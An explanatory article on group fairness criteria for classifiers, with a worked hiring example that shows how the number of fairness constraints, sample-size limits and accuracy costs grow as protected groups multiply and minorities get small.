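# Group fairness with many protected groups: constraint counts, age bins, small minorities, and the limits of fair classifiers

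## What group fairness asks of a classifier

Group fairness is a family of statistical criteria for judging automated decisions about people. Each criterion compares a rate, such as the share of applicants accepted, across protected groups, which are sets of people who share an attribute such as race, sex or age. The criteria draw partly on law. Under the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the selection rate of any race, sex or ethnic group should be at least 80 per cent of the rate of the most-selected group. Machine learning researchers have since turned rules of this kind into formal constraints on classifiers, and most of the early theory deals with the case of two groups.

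Real populations have more groups than that, and the groups differ greatly in size. Whether one classifier can be fair to all of them depends on what "can" means, how fairness is defined, and what information the classifier may use.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A binary classifier gives each person one of two labels, 1 for "select" or 0 for "reject". Most classifiers work in two steps. First, a model uses the facts recorded about a person (the features) to compute a risk score, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the person's true label is 1. The decision maker then sets a threshold, say 0.5, and selects everyone whose score is above it.

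Consider an employer with 10,000 job applicants in five groups of 6,000, 2,000, 1,200, 600 and 200 people. In every group 10 per cent of the applicants are qualified, or 600, 200, 120, 60 and 20 people. The true label is 1 for a qualified applicant and 0 for an unqualified one.

Suppose the employer's classifier selects 480 of the 600 qualified people in the largest group and 540 of its 5,400 unqualified people. The true positive rate is the share of qualified people selected, 480/600 = 0.8. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified people selected, 540/5,400 = 0.1. Lowering the score threshold for selection raises both rates. The pairs of rates that a single score can produce at different thresholds form its ROC curve.

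The two rates also fix the selection rate, the share of the whole group that the classifier selects. With TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, and π for the share of the group that is qualified (its base rate), Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, write it as

selection rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR.

In the largest group this comes to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17, or 1,020 people out of 6,000.

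### Three definitions of fairness

Here, h = 1 means that the classifier selects a person, A is the person's group, and Y is the true label. Three criteria are the most common in the literature, and each must hold for every pair of groups a and b.

- Demographic parity (equal selection rates): P(h = 1 | A = a) = P(h = 1 | A = b).
- Equal opportunity (equal true positive rates): P(h = 1 | A = a, Y = 1) = P(h = 1 | A = b, Y = 1).
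- Equalized odds (equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates): P(h = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(h = 1 | A = b, Y = y), for both y = 1 and y = 0.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds because they found demographic parity both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because an employer can satisfy it while choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in another. If the employer applies the classifier above to the largest group and draws 34 names at random from the smallest, both groups have a selection rate of 0.17, but a qualified applicant's chance of selection is 0.8 in the largest group and 0.17 in the smallest. Hardt and his co-authors point out that this can happen without malice when a group supplies little training data.

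Demographic parity is too strong because it rules out perfect classifiers wherever base rates differ. If 30 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of another were qualified, an employer who selected exactly the qualified people would violate demographic parity but satisfy equalized odds, since the true positive rate would be 1 and the false positive rate 0 in both groups.

Equalized odds has its own weakness because it relies on the true label. Tang and Zhang (2022) observe in *Attainability and Optimality* that anyone who conditions on the label assumes that the process behind the recorded data was unbiased. If "qualified" in the employer's records means "a past manager promoted this person", a classifier that satisfies equalized odds can pass on that manager's prejudices. Demographic parity doesn't use the label, so it avoids this problem.

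The two criteria can conflict. When two groups have the same true and false positive rates, the formula above makes their selection rates differ by (π_a − π_b) × (TPR − FPR). This difference is zero only if the base rates match or if TPR equals FPR, which means the classifier selects unqualified people at the same rate as qualified ones. Xian and Zhao (2024) note in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* that, in general, only constant classifiers satisfy both criteria exactly. In the example here, every group has a base rate of 10 per cent, so this conflict doesn't arise and the only difficulties come from the number and size of the groups.

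### Tolerance

Exact equality is rarely practical, so most methods let any two groups' rates differ by up to a tolerance γ (gamma). Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, define approximate equalized odds by applying this limit to every pair of groups. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, compare each group with the average over everyone and report the largest difference, the max gap. If no two groups differ by more than γ, the max gap is at most γ, and if the max gap is g, no two groups differ by more than 2g.

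The choice between a difference and a ratio matters more. Suppose the employer selects 17 per cent of each of the four larger groups and 13 per cent of the smallest (26 of 200 people). The difference is 0.04, which passes a tolerance of 0.05. The ratio is 0.13/0.17, or about 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule. When selection rates are low, a tolerance that looks strict can permit a large relative disadvantage.

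### Whether the classifier may use the group

An attribute-aware classifier may use a person's group when it makes a decision, and an attribute-blind one may not. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, proved that the most accurate classifier that meets demographic parity, exactly or within a tolerance, is attribute-aware. It scores everyone, then applies a separate threshold to each group. Narrowing a gap in selection rates requires reversing some decisions, and reversing the closest calls loses the least accuracy. These are the highest-scoring people rejected in the group selected less often and the lowest-scoring people selected in the other.

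Group thresholds also do well in practice for equalized odds. Cruz and Hardt trained more than ten thousand models, most of them on US census data, with many fairness methods. Setting group thresholds on the most accurate model matched or beat every other method at every level of tolerance for unequal error rates. Their main tests used the four largest racial groups, in datasets of 600,000 to 2.3 million rows, so the result is weak evidence about a group of 200 people.

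Setting a separate cutoff for each group may be illegal. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42* (2011), an employer may not use different cutoff scores on employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A US employer therefore could not set five cutoffs for five racial groups on such a test.

One response is to use group membership during training but withhold it from the finished classifier. Lipton and his co-authors tried this on 2,000 synthetic job candidates. Past hiring in their data depended only on work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. The attribute-blind classifier came close to parity by rewarding hair length, which is unrelated to skill but correlates with sex. It rejected some short-haired women whom an unconstrained classifier would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men whom it would have turned down. They also proved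 that, at the same selection rates, such a classifier is never more accurate than one that sets a separate threshold for each group. Withholding group membership can therefore reduce accuracy, and some of the resulting errors can harm members of the group that the constraint was meant to help.

### Randomized classifiers

A randomized classifier assigns each person a probability of selection rather than a fixed decision. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) gives a small example of why this helps. Its distribution can be written as eight applicants, four in each of two groups. In group A, three applicants are qualified, and all four have the same features. In group D, one qualified and one unqualified applicant share the same features, and the other two, both unqualified, share a different set.

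A deterministic rule must treat the four people in group A identically, so it selects all of them or none. Demographic parity then requires the same choice for group D, and either way the rule makes four mistakes on the eight people. A randomized rule can select each person in group A with probability 1/2. In group D, it can select the two look-alikes and reject the other two. Both groups then have a selection rate of 1/2, and the expected number of mistakes falls to three.

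Equalized odds often requires randomization. Two groups satisfy it only where their true and false positive rates both match, and their ROC curves may meet only at the endpoints, where the classifier accepts everyone or no one. Hardt et al. solve this with two thresholds per group. The classifier rejects everyone below the lower threshold, accepts everyone above the higher one, and accepts those in between with a fixed probability. Each group can then reach any point between its ROC curve and the diagonal line of random guessing, and a fair classifier can use any point that every group can reach.

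Tang and Zhang studied whether a classifier can satisfy equalized odds even with unlimited data. A deterministic classifier often cannot, because the feature values it selects must have exactly the same total probability among the qualified members of every group, and likewise among the unqualified. They proved that a non-trivial randomized classifier satisfying equalized odds exists under mild assumptions.

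A randomized classifier can give the same person different answers on different days, a drawback that Agarwal and Deshpande acknowledge. This objection is part of a wider criticism of group criteria, which is that a model can meet them while treating individuals within a group inconsistently or arbitrarily (*Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures*, 2026).

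### The classifier that treats everyone alike

A randomized rule can ignore all information about the applicants and select each with the same probability p. Then P(h = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = p for every group a and both labels y. The selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate all equal p in every group, so the rule satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds exactly. Selecting everyone is the case p = 1, selecting nobody is p = 0, and flipping a fair coin for each applicant is p = 1/2.

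This argument holds for any number of groups, including groups that overlap, as women and people over 60 do. Xian and Zhao prove it for their whole class of criteria. The comparison of options below covers the 10,000 applicants and assumes that the score-based classifier has the same error rates in all five groups.

| Rule | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Expected mistakes |
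|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Select everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9,000 |
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| Score-based classifier | 0.17 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1,100 |

All four rules are fair by both criteria, but the one that makes the fewest mistakes selects nobody. Only 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants are qualified, so rejecting everyone is right for 90 per cent of them. The score-based classifier is right for 89 per cent, because it misses 200 qualified people and wrongly selects 900 others. Raw accuracy is therefore a poor measure of usefulness here. Hardt and his co-authors use a loss function, which sets a separate penalty for each kind of mistake. If the penalty for missing a qualified applicant is more than 1.125 times the penalty for wrongly selecting an unqualified one, the score-based classifier has a lower loss than selecting nobody.

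A coin flip does not satisfy every fairness criterion. Predictive parity requires that the qualified share of those selected be equal across groups. A coin flip selects a cross-section of each group, so that share is the group's base rate, and the coin flip violates predictive parity when base rates differ. Jiang and Dobriban impose predictive parity, demographic parity and equalized odds together, and in their setting the constraints can be impossible to satisfy.

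### Three meanings of "feasible"

Under demographic parity and equalized odds, then, a fair classifier always exists. Researchers who call a fairness problem infeasible usually mean something narrower than that no fair classifier exists, so the word needs one of three definitions each time it appears.

A problem is feasible in the existence sense if some classifier satisfies the constraints. Demographic parity and equalized odds are feasible in this sense with any number of groups and any tolerance, because a classifier that decides by coin flip satisfies both.

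A problem is feasible in the usefulness sense if some classifier satisfies the constraints and is also useful. At a minimum, the classifier must have a lower expected loss than the best rule that ignores all information about the applicants, and an employer will normally require more. Feasibility in this sense depends on the population, on how well the features predict the label in each group, and on whether the classifier may use group membership. It does not depend on sample size, because it is defined for a fully known population.

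In the learning sense, a problem is feasible if the available data are enough to find a fair and useful classifier and to verify that it is fair. This depends heavily on sample size. Hardt and his co-authors set the issue aside because, with reasonably balanced groups and labels, the relevant probabilities "can be estimated to very high accuracy from samples". A group with 20 qualified members does not meet that condition. Jiang and Dobriban warn that with a small sample, estimation error can itself make the constraints infeasible.

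Agarwal, Beygelzimer and their co-authors show that, for most families of classifiers, the excess error of their learned classifier shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the size of the whole dataset. The possible violation of demographic parity shrinks only with the square root of the group's own size, and the possible violation of equalized odds only with the square root of the number of people who share both a group and a true label. The smallest such set, called the smallest cell, has 20 people in the example. The employer can therefore use all 10,000 applicants to learn to predict accurately, but only 20 to learn to treat the qualified members of the smallest group fairly.

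The standard error puts numbers on this. It is the typical distance between a rate measured on a sample and the true rate, and for a rate r measured on n people it equals

sqrt(r(1 − r)/n).

The table applies the formula to a classifier whose true rates are the same in every group.

| Group size | Qualified people | Standard error of selection rate (0.17) | Standard error of true positive rate (0.8) |
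|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 600 | 0.005 | 0.016 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.008 | 0.028 |
| 1,200 | 120 | 0.011 | 0.037 |
| 600 | 60 | 0.015 | 0.052 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.027 | 0.089 |

Demographic parity is the easier criterion to check, because every member of a group counts towards the selection rate and only the qualified tenth counts towards the true positive rate. In the smallest group, one qualified applicant moves the measured true positive rate by 0.05, which is a common tolerance. Even if the classifier's true rate is 0.8, the measured rate will be off by more than 0.05 about 40 per cent of the time.

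## How the number of constraints grows with the number of groups

Each additional group in a fairness comparison adds at least one condition for the classifier to meet. Demographic parity requires the employer's five selection rates to be equal, so r₁ = r₂ = r₃ = r₄ = r₅. Each of the four equals signs is a separate condition, so K groups give K − 1 independent equalities. Equalized odds requires one such chain of equalities for the true positive rates and another for the false positive rates, which gives 2(K − 1) conditions.

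Agarwal and colleagues instead set each group's rate equal to the rate over everyone. This gives K equalities for demographic parity and 2K for equalized odds, but one equality in each set of K is redundant because the overall rate is a weighted average of the group rates. If four of the five groups match it, the fifth must too.

### Inequalities, pairs and centres

A tolerance γ replaces each equality with two inequalities, which require a group's rate to be at most γ above the overall rate and at most γ below it. Demographic parity then has 2K constraints and equalized odds has 4K.

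With a tolerance, the last group's constraint is no longer redundant. Suppose the employer selects 17 per cent of each of the four larger groups and nobody from the smallest, which has 200 of the 10,000 applicants. The overall selection rate is 0.98 × 0.17 = 0.1666. The four larger groups are within 0.004 of it, so they pass even a strict tolerance of 0.01, and only the fifth group's constraint is violated.

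Limiting the gap between every two groups takes more constraints, because K groups form K(K − 1)/2 pairs and each pair needs two inequalities, since either group could have the higher rate. Xian and Zhao avoid this quadratic growth by introducing a common centre, q. No two rates differ by more than γ exactly when some q lies within γ/2 of every rate. If such a q exists, any two rates are at most γ apart. Conversely, if no two rates are more than γ apart, the midpoint between the highest and lowest rates is a suitable q. The optimizer chooses q together with the classifier, so the count returns to 2K for demographic parity and 4K for equalized odds.

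The centre can differ from the overall rate. If the employer selects 17 per cent of each of the four larger groups and 13 per cent of the smallest, the centre is 0.15 and every group is within 0.02 of it. The overall rate is 0.169, and the smallest group is 0.039 below that. This classifier would therefore fail a limit of 0.02 around the overall rate, although no two groups' rates differ by more than 0.04.

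Comparing every group with one reference group also keeps the count linear. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) applies fairness constraints to the models that score a language model's answers during training. Its reference-group version has 2(K − 1) constraints for demographic parity and 4(K − 1) for equalized odds. Using fewer constraints weakens the guarantee, because two groups that are each within γ of the reference group can be 2γ apart. With a reference rate of 0.17 and a tolerance of 0.05, rates of 0.12 and 0.22 both pass. Halving the tolerance restores the guarantee but rejects some classifiers that a pairwise limit of 0.05 would allow, such as one with a rate of 0.13 for the reference group and 0.17 for every other group.

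| Groups (K) | Equalities, demographic parity | Equalities, equalized odds | Inequalities, demographic parity | Inequalities, equalized odds | Pairs of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 9 | 18 | 20 | 40 | 45 |
| 60 | 59 | 118 | 120 | 240 | 1,770 |

With 60 groups, comparing every pair under equalized odds would take 7,080 inequalities (1,770 pairs × 2 error rates × 2 directions), while comparing each group with a common centre takes 240.

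### Separate and combined attributes

A few common attributes can produce sixty groups. Suppose the employer records two sexes, six races and five age bins. If it requires equal selection rates separately across the sexes, the races and the age bins, it needs 1 + 5 + 4 = 10 equalities. If it compares every combination of sex, race and age, it has 2 × 6 × 5 = 60 groups and needs 59 equalities.

Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, call the separate comparisons marginal fairness and the combined one intersectional fairness. Intersectional parity implies marginal parity, because the selection rate for women is an average of the rates for women of each race and age. The reverse does not hold. For example, an employer with four equally large groups of applicants might select 30 per cent of men under 40 and of women aged 40 and over,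 but only 4 per cent of men aged 40 and over and of women under 40. Men, women, younger applicants and older applicants would all have a selection rate of 17 per cent, so every marginal comparison would pass, but rates for the combined groups would differ by up to 26 percentage points.

The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) suggests that an audit in Europe may have to cover several thousand subgroups. Its example combines three yes-or-no attributes (such as same-sex orientation), a gender attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 subgroups. The paper notes that this count may be too low because Europe has more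 ethnic groups and nationalities than the example includes. The count also leaves out age, and adding five age bins would raise it to 12,960.

If an auditor treated the attributes in the European example separately, demographic parity would need 3 + 2 + 8 + 11 = 24 equalities. Combining all the attributes raises this to 2,591, and equalized odds needs 5,182. A pairwise formulation would have to compare about 3.36 million pairs of subgroups, while the centre version has one two-sided limit on the selection rate for each of the 2,592 subgroups.

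The number of equalities also grows with the number of possible labels. A classifier that sorts people into m classes has m(m − 1) independent rates in each group, because for each true class the m prediction probabilities must sum to one. Equalized odds therefore requires (K − 1) × m(m − 1) equalities, or 2(K − 1) when m = 2. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) reports one of the few experiments that vary the number of groups. It used photographs of faces with 2, 4 and 8 groups, formed by combining attributes such as "young" and "male", and with 4, 8 and 16 classes respectively. The target tolerance for equalized odds was 0.05, and the better of the paper's two methods had a measured unfairness of 0.06 with 2 groups, 0.08 with 4 and 0.26 with 8. The number of groups rose fourfold while the number of equalities rose from 12 to 1,680, so the experiment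 cannot separate the effect of more groups from that of more classes.

### Whether a long list of constraints is a problem

In *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) consider a survey with six religions, seven races, twenty countries of origin and three sexual orientations, which gives 2,520 combinations. They argue that adding a thousand or more linear constraints to an optimization problem could make the solution "suboptimal or infeasible".

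Some classifier always satisfies equal false negative rates, because selecting everyone gives every group a false negative rate of zero. This criterion is equivalent to equal opportunity, since the false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate. Lawless, Dash and colleagues (2023) use a similar trivial solution in *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation*. Their classifier is a short list of rules, and anyone who meets at least one rule gets a positive label. An empty list selects nobody, which gives every group a false negative rate of one, so their solver can start from that fair classifier and look for a better one.

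The worry about suboptimal solutions is better founded, because adding a constraint can never lower the smallest achievable error and may raise it. Any such loss of accuracy is separate from whether a computer can handle the full list of constraints.

For many solvers, the fairness constraints are a small part of the optimization problem. Lawless and colleagues formulate training as an integer program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Their fair version has two constraints for every positive training example, which would be 2,000 for the employer's 1,000 qualified applicants. They note that the number of fairness constraints grows linearly with the number of groups. For five groups, equalized odds would add about 20 constraints.

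### A game between a learner and an auditor

Agarwal and colleagues avoid solving for all the constraints at once. Their method is a game between two procedures: a learner, which picks a classifier, and an auditor, which penalizes it for unfairness. The auditor has one multiplier λ for each inequality constraint, a number of zero or more that sets the price of breaking that constraint. The learner's cost is

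error rate + Σ λ × (gap − tolerance),

where the sum runs over all the constraints. The learner tries to make this cost small and the auditor tries to make it large, subject to a cap B on the sum of the multipliers. The game proceeds in rounds.

1. The auditor starts with equal multipliers on all the constraints.
2. The learner trains the classifier that has the lowest cost at the current multipliers.
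3. The auditor measures every gap on the training data. It raises the weight on constraints that the classifier breaks and lowers the weight on those it meets with room to spare.
4. The method averages all the classifiers so far into one randomized classifier. It stops when neither side could gain more than a small amount ν by changing its choice, and otherwise returns to step 2.

Step 2 needs no special fairness software, because the multipliers translate into a cost for each individual decision. Under demographic parity, the extra cost of selecting a member of group a is

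δ_a = λ_a/p_a − Σ λ_b,

where p_a is the group's share of the data and the sum runs over all groups. Here λ_a combines the group's two multipliers into one number, which is positive if the classifier selects the group too often and negative if it selects the group too rarely.

Suppose the classifier selects too few people from the employer's smallest group, and the auditor sets λ to −0.01 for that group and zero for the others. The smallest group's share is 0.02, so the extra cost of selecting one of its members is −0.01/0.02 + 0.01 = −0.49, while for everyone else it is +0.01. Selecting an unqualified person normally costs 1, but in the smallest group it now costs only 0.51. If the classifier may use group membership, its best response is to lower the score threshold from 0.5 to 0.255 in the smallest group and raise it to 0.505 in the other four. The game here produces separate thresholds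 for each group, the form that Lipton and his co-authors proved optimal for demographic parity.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the game ends within 16B² ln(2K + 1)/ν² rounds for demographic parity and 16B² ln(4K + 1)/ν² for equalized odds. The number of groups appears only inside the logarithm. Compared with two groups, five groups raise the limit for demographic parity by a factor of ln 11/ln 5, or about 1.5, sixty groups by a factor of 3, and the 2,592 European subgroups by a factor of 5.3. The logarithm comes from step 3, in which the auditor updates its weights by multiplying them. Repeated multiplication can shift nearly all the weight onto one of a thousand constraints in only a few times as many steps as it would need with two.

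The cap B need not grow with the number of groups either. Apart from sampling error, which depends on the size of each group, the final classifier can exceed its tolerance by at most (1 + 2ν)/B, which does not depend on K. Halving ν quadruples the limit on rounds, a bigger increase than going from two groups to sixty.

These limits are a useful guide to growth but don't predict running time. With B = 20 and ν = 0.01, the formula allows more than 100 million rounds for two groups, but the method stops as soon as it reaches the target precision. Agarwal and colleagues tested it on at most four groups, formed from sex and a two-way division of race, so the claim that it can handle many groups rests more on the proof than on their experiments.

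### Searching a grid of multipliers

The game returns a randomized classifier. For an employer who wants a deterministic one, Agarwal and colleagues offer a simpler procedure. The employer lists candidate values for the multipliers, trains one classifier for each combination, and keeps the one with the best balance of accuracy and fairness.

The search can skip one group because the cost adjustments, weighted by group shares, always sum to zero. In the example above, 0.02 × (−0.49) + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0. If the employer sets the adjustments for four of five groups, that determines the fifth. The grid therefore has K − 1 dimensions for demographic parity and 2(K − 1) for equalized odds, the same as the number of independent equalities.

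With two groups, the grid has one dimension for demographic parity and two for equalized odds, so 20 values per dimension give 20 classifiers for demographic parity and 400 for equalized odds. Each additional group multiplies these counts by 20 and 400, respectively. With four groups, the grid has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, and Agarwal and colleagues judged the search "prohibitively costly".

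| Groups | Limit on game rounds, demographic parity (two groups = 1) | Limit on game rounds, equalized odds (two groups = 1) | Grid trials, demographic parity | Grid trials, equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 400 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 160,000 | 25.6 billion |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 512 billion | 2.6 × 10²³ |
| 60 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 5.8 × 10⁷⁶ | 3.3 × 10¹⁵³ |

If training one classifier took a second, the five-group grid would take about two days for demographic parity and about 800 years for equalized odds. Adding constraints therefore slows the game only mildly but makes the grid impractical, although both methods use the same multipliers.

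Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, find a deterministic classifier without a grid. They place a lower and an upper bound on each group's rate, which again makes 2K inequalities. They also use one multiplier per group, but find all the multipliers together by solving a convex optimization problem, which has no false minima and can be solved in polynomial time.

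Their method can also enforce a ratio such as the four-fifths rule. For example, if every group's selection rate lies between 0.16 and 0.20, the lowest rate is at least 80 per cent of the highest. The best interval is unknown in advance, so the algorithm solves the problem for a series of intervals and keeps the most accurate result. With a target ratio of 0.8 and a permitted error of 0.01, it needs 80 runs, regardless of the number of groups. But the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of fairness criteria, and imposing two at once with the same permitted error takes around 10,000 runs.

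### Adding constraints only when a classifier breaks them

Even a method that scales linearly with the number of groups is hard to run when there are millions of them. Xian and Zhao note that their linear program grows exponentially with the number of combined attributes, and suggest that an iterative game could avoid this.

Němeček and colleagues count every combination of attribute values, including partial ones such as "women over 60 of any race". Because each attribute can also be left open, the employer's two sexes, six races and five age bins define 3 × 7 × 6 − 1 = 125 overlapping groups. Across five US census datasets, the total ranges from 1,229 subgroups with four protected attributes to 56,008,799 with twelve.

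The solver begins with no fairness constraints. Whenever it finds a candidate classifier, a second search looks for a subgroup that the candidate treats too unequally. If there is one, the solver adds a constraint for that subgroup alone and continues. Training never needed more than 47 of these constraints, and the average was about 12 on the dataset with 56 million subgroups. Most constraints in the full list are redundant in practice, since a classifier that satisfies the few hardest ones usually satisfies the rest.

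Few constraints are needed partly because of the fairness measure. Němeček and colleagues compare false positive rates, but they multiply each subgroup's gap by the fraction of all people who are in the subgroup and have a negative true label. They usually limited this product to 0.01 and trained on 10,000 people at a time. A subgroup with fewer than 100 people with negative labels therefore could not exceed the limit, however large its gap. Without the weighting, many more subgroups could exceed it.

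The method also shifts the difficulty from handling the constraints to finding the worst-treated subgroup. Němeček and colleagues cite a proof that no efficient algorithm can solve this search problem in general, and they use a solver whose running time can grow exponentially. They limited each search to five minutes during training.

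## What each added group costs in accuracy

If the employer knows the whole population of applicants and the exact probability that each one is qualified, any accuracy it loses by treating groups equally comes from the fairness constraint itself rather than from small-sample noise. That loss depends less on the number of groups than on the fairness criterion the employer adopts and how well the score works for the group it predicts worst.

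### The best classifier under demographic parity

An applicant's score s is now the exact probability that the applicant is qualified. Selecting them is a mistake with probability 1 − s, and rejecting them is a mistake with probability s. With no fairness constraint, the most accurate rule therefore selects everyone whose score is above 1/2.

Demographic parity requires the same selection rate r in every group. The best classifier follows in two steps.

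1. Hold r fixed. Within each group, the employer makes the fewest mistakes by selecting the top-scoring share r. This gives group a its own threshold T_a, the score of the last person selected.
2. Choose r. Raising r slightly brings in people from group a whose scores are close to T_a. Each of them changes the expected number of mistakes by (1 − T_a) − T_a = 1 − 2T_a. Group a is a share p_a of the population, so the total change is proportional to Σ p_a(1 − 2T_a). At the best r this sum is zero, because otherwise a small move up or down would reduce mistakes.

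The second step can be rewritten as

Σ p_a (T_a − 1/2) = 0.

Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022) proved in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* that, for any number of groups, the best classifier shifts each group's threshold away from 1/2, and the shifts sum to zero when weighted by group share. If the two kinds of mistake carry different penalties, another number replaces 1/2.

When the minority is 2 per cent of the population, the rule gives 0.02 × (minority shift) = −0.98 × (majority shift), so the minority's threshold moves 49 times as far as the majority's. The thresholds of 0.255 and 0.505 in the earlier game between a learner and an auditor fit this pattern, with shifts of −0.245 and +0.005. Thresholds must lie between 0 and 1, so the minority's can shift by at most 0.5 and the majority's by at most about 0.01.

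To see how much the shifts reduce accuracy, suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in group A and between 0 and 0.8 in group B. Without a constraint, the classifier selects 50 per cent of group A and 37.5 per cent of group B.

| Population | Threshold, group A | Threshold, group B | Common selection rate | Extra mistakes per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B equally large | 0.556 | 0.444 | 44.4% | 35 |
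| B is 2 per cent | 0.502 | 0.402 | 49.8% | 2.5 |

When group B is small, the employer closes the gap almost entirely by changing decisions about group B, so few decisions change.

The accuracy loss shrinks further if selection rates only have to lie within some band. A group whose unconstrained rate is already inside the band keeps its threshold of 1/2, and any other group's rate moves only to the nearest edge. Adding a group that resembles the existing ones then does not reduce accuracy.

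### Why a tiny group is cheap under demographic parity

Suppose the employer has a fair classifier that selects 17 per cent of each of four groups, and a fifth group, with a share p_a of the population, joins the comparison. The employer can leave the classifier unchanged for the first four groups and choose a threshold for the fifth that selects 17 per cent of its members. Only decisions in the fifth group change, so the overall error rate rises by at most p_a.

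For the group of 200 applicants, that limit is 200 mistakes out of 10,000 decisions, and the real figure is much smaller. Even a lottery that selects 17 per cent of the group makes only about 47 mistakes on average, while rejecting everyone in the group makes 20. By the same argument, ten new groups with a combined share of 2 per cent reduce accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, the same limit as for one group of that size.

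Requiring equal selection rates can reduce accuracy by several percentage points when the groups are large. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng built a synthetic population in which one group, 70 per cent of the people, had a base rate of 0.7 and the other had a base rate of 0.4. The best possible accuracy fell from 0.782 when selection rates could differ by 0.30 to 0.735 when they had to match. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) reports a smaller loss on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. The classifier's accuracy was 0.808 when a gap of 0.14 between two groups was allowed and 0.791 when the target was no gap.

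The limit of p_a also depends on the classifier being attribute-aware. Xian and Zhao show that the best attribute-blind classifier replaces group membership with the probability of membership, given the person's features. The auditor's adjustments were −0.49 to the cost of selecting a member of the smallest group and +0.01 for everyone else. If an applicant's features suggest a 10 per cent chance of belonging to the smallest group, the adjustment is 0.1 × (−0.49) + 0.9 × 0.01 = −0.04. This applies to everyone with those features, on average nine in ten of whom belong to other groups. An attribute-blind employer must therefore change many decisions outside the small group to change the selection rate inside it, and the loss in accuracy can exceed the group's share.

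### Why equalized odds can be expensive

Equalized odds requires all groups to share one point on the ROC plot, and that point must lie between every group's ROC curve and the diagonal. Adding a group can therefore shrink the set of possible points but never enlarge it.

Suppose that at a false positive rate of 0.1 the score reaches a true positive rate of 0.8 in the employer's four larger groups but only 0.3 in the group of 200. The larger groups contain 980 qualified people. Without a constraint, the employer selects 784 of them, along with 6 of the 20 qualified people in the smallest group. Strict equalized odds at the same false positive rate lowers the true positive rate to 0.3 in every group. The employer then selects 294 qualified people from the larger groups, 490 fewer than before, and still selects 6 from the smallest.

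To reach the lower rate, the employer has to ignore information it already has. It could apply the score to a random two-sevenths of applicants from the larger groups and give each of the rest a 10 per cent chance in a lottery. The true positive rate is then 2/7 × 0.8 + 5/7 × 0.1 = 0.3, and the false positive rate stays at 0.1.

The next table compares the criteria when the smallest group's ROC curve consists of two straight lines meeting at (0.1, 0.3). For demographic parity and equal opportunity, the larger groups' decisions are held fixed, so the best classifier would do at least as well as the table shows.

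| Criterion | Qualified people selected, larger groups | Qualified people selected, smallest group | Unqualified people selected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 784 | 6 | 900 | 1,110 |
| Demographic parity | 784 | 7 | 909 | 1,118 |
| Equal opportunity | 784 | 16 | 1,016 | 1,216 |
| Equalized odds | 294 | 6 | 900 | 1,600 |

Equal opportunity constrains only the true positive rate. The smallest group can match a rate of 0.8 if the employer accepts a false positive rate of 0.74 within that group, and again only that group loses accuracy. Equalized odds reduces accuracy more because it requires both rates to be equal across groups. The smallest group can no longer compensate with a higher false positive rate, so the other groups have to be classified less accurately to match it.

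Strict equalized odds can even make the score useless. In the larger groups, using the score is better than selecting nobody if the penalty for missing a qualified applicant is more than 1.125 times the penalty for selecting an unqualified one. Including the fifth group under strict equalized odds raises that threshold to 3. If the ratio of the two penalties is between 1.125 and 3, the best strictly fair rule is to reject everyone.

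If the score carries no information about the fifth group, that group's ROC curve is the diagonal, and the only points that all five groups share have equal true and false positive rates. The employer must then decide about all 10,000 applicants by lottery, however accurate the score is for the other 9,800. A group of any size can have this effect, even one with a share of 0.01 per cent. In the terms defined earlier, the problem is still feasible in the existence sense but not in the usefulness sense. Under demographic parity, by contrast, the employer could run a lottery for the fifth group alone.

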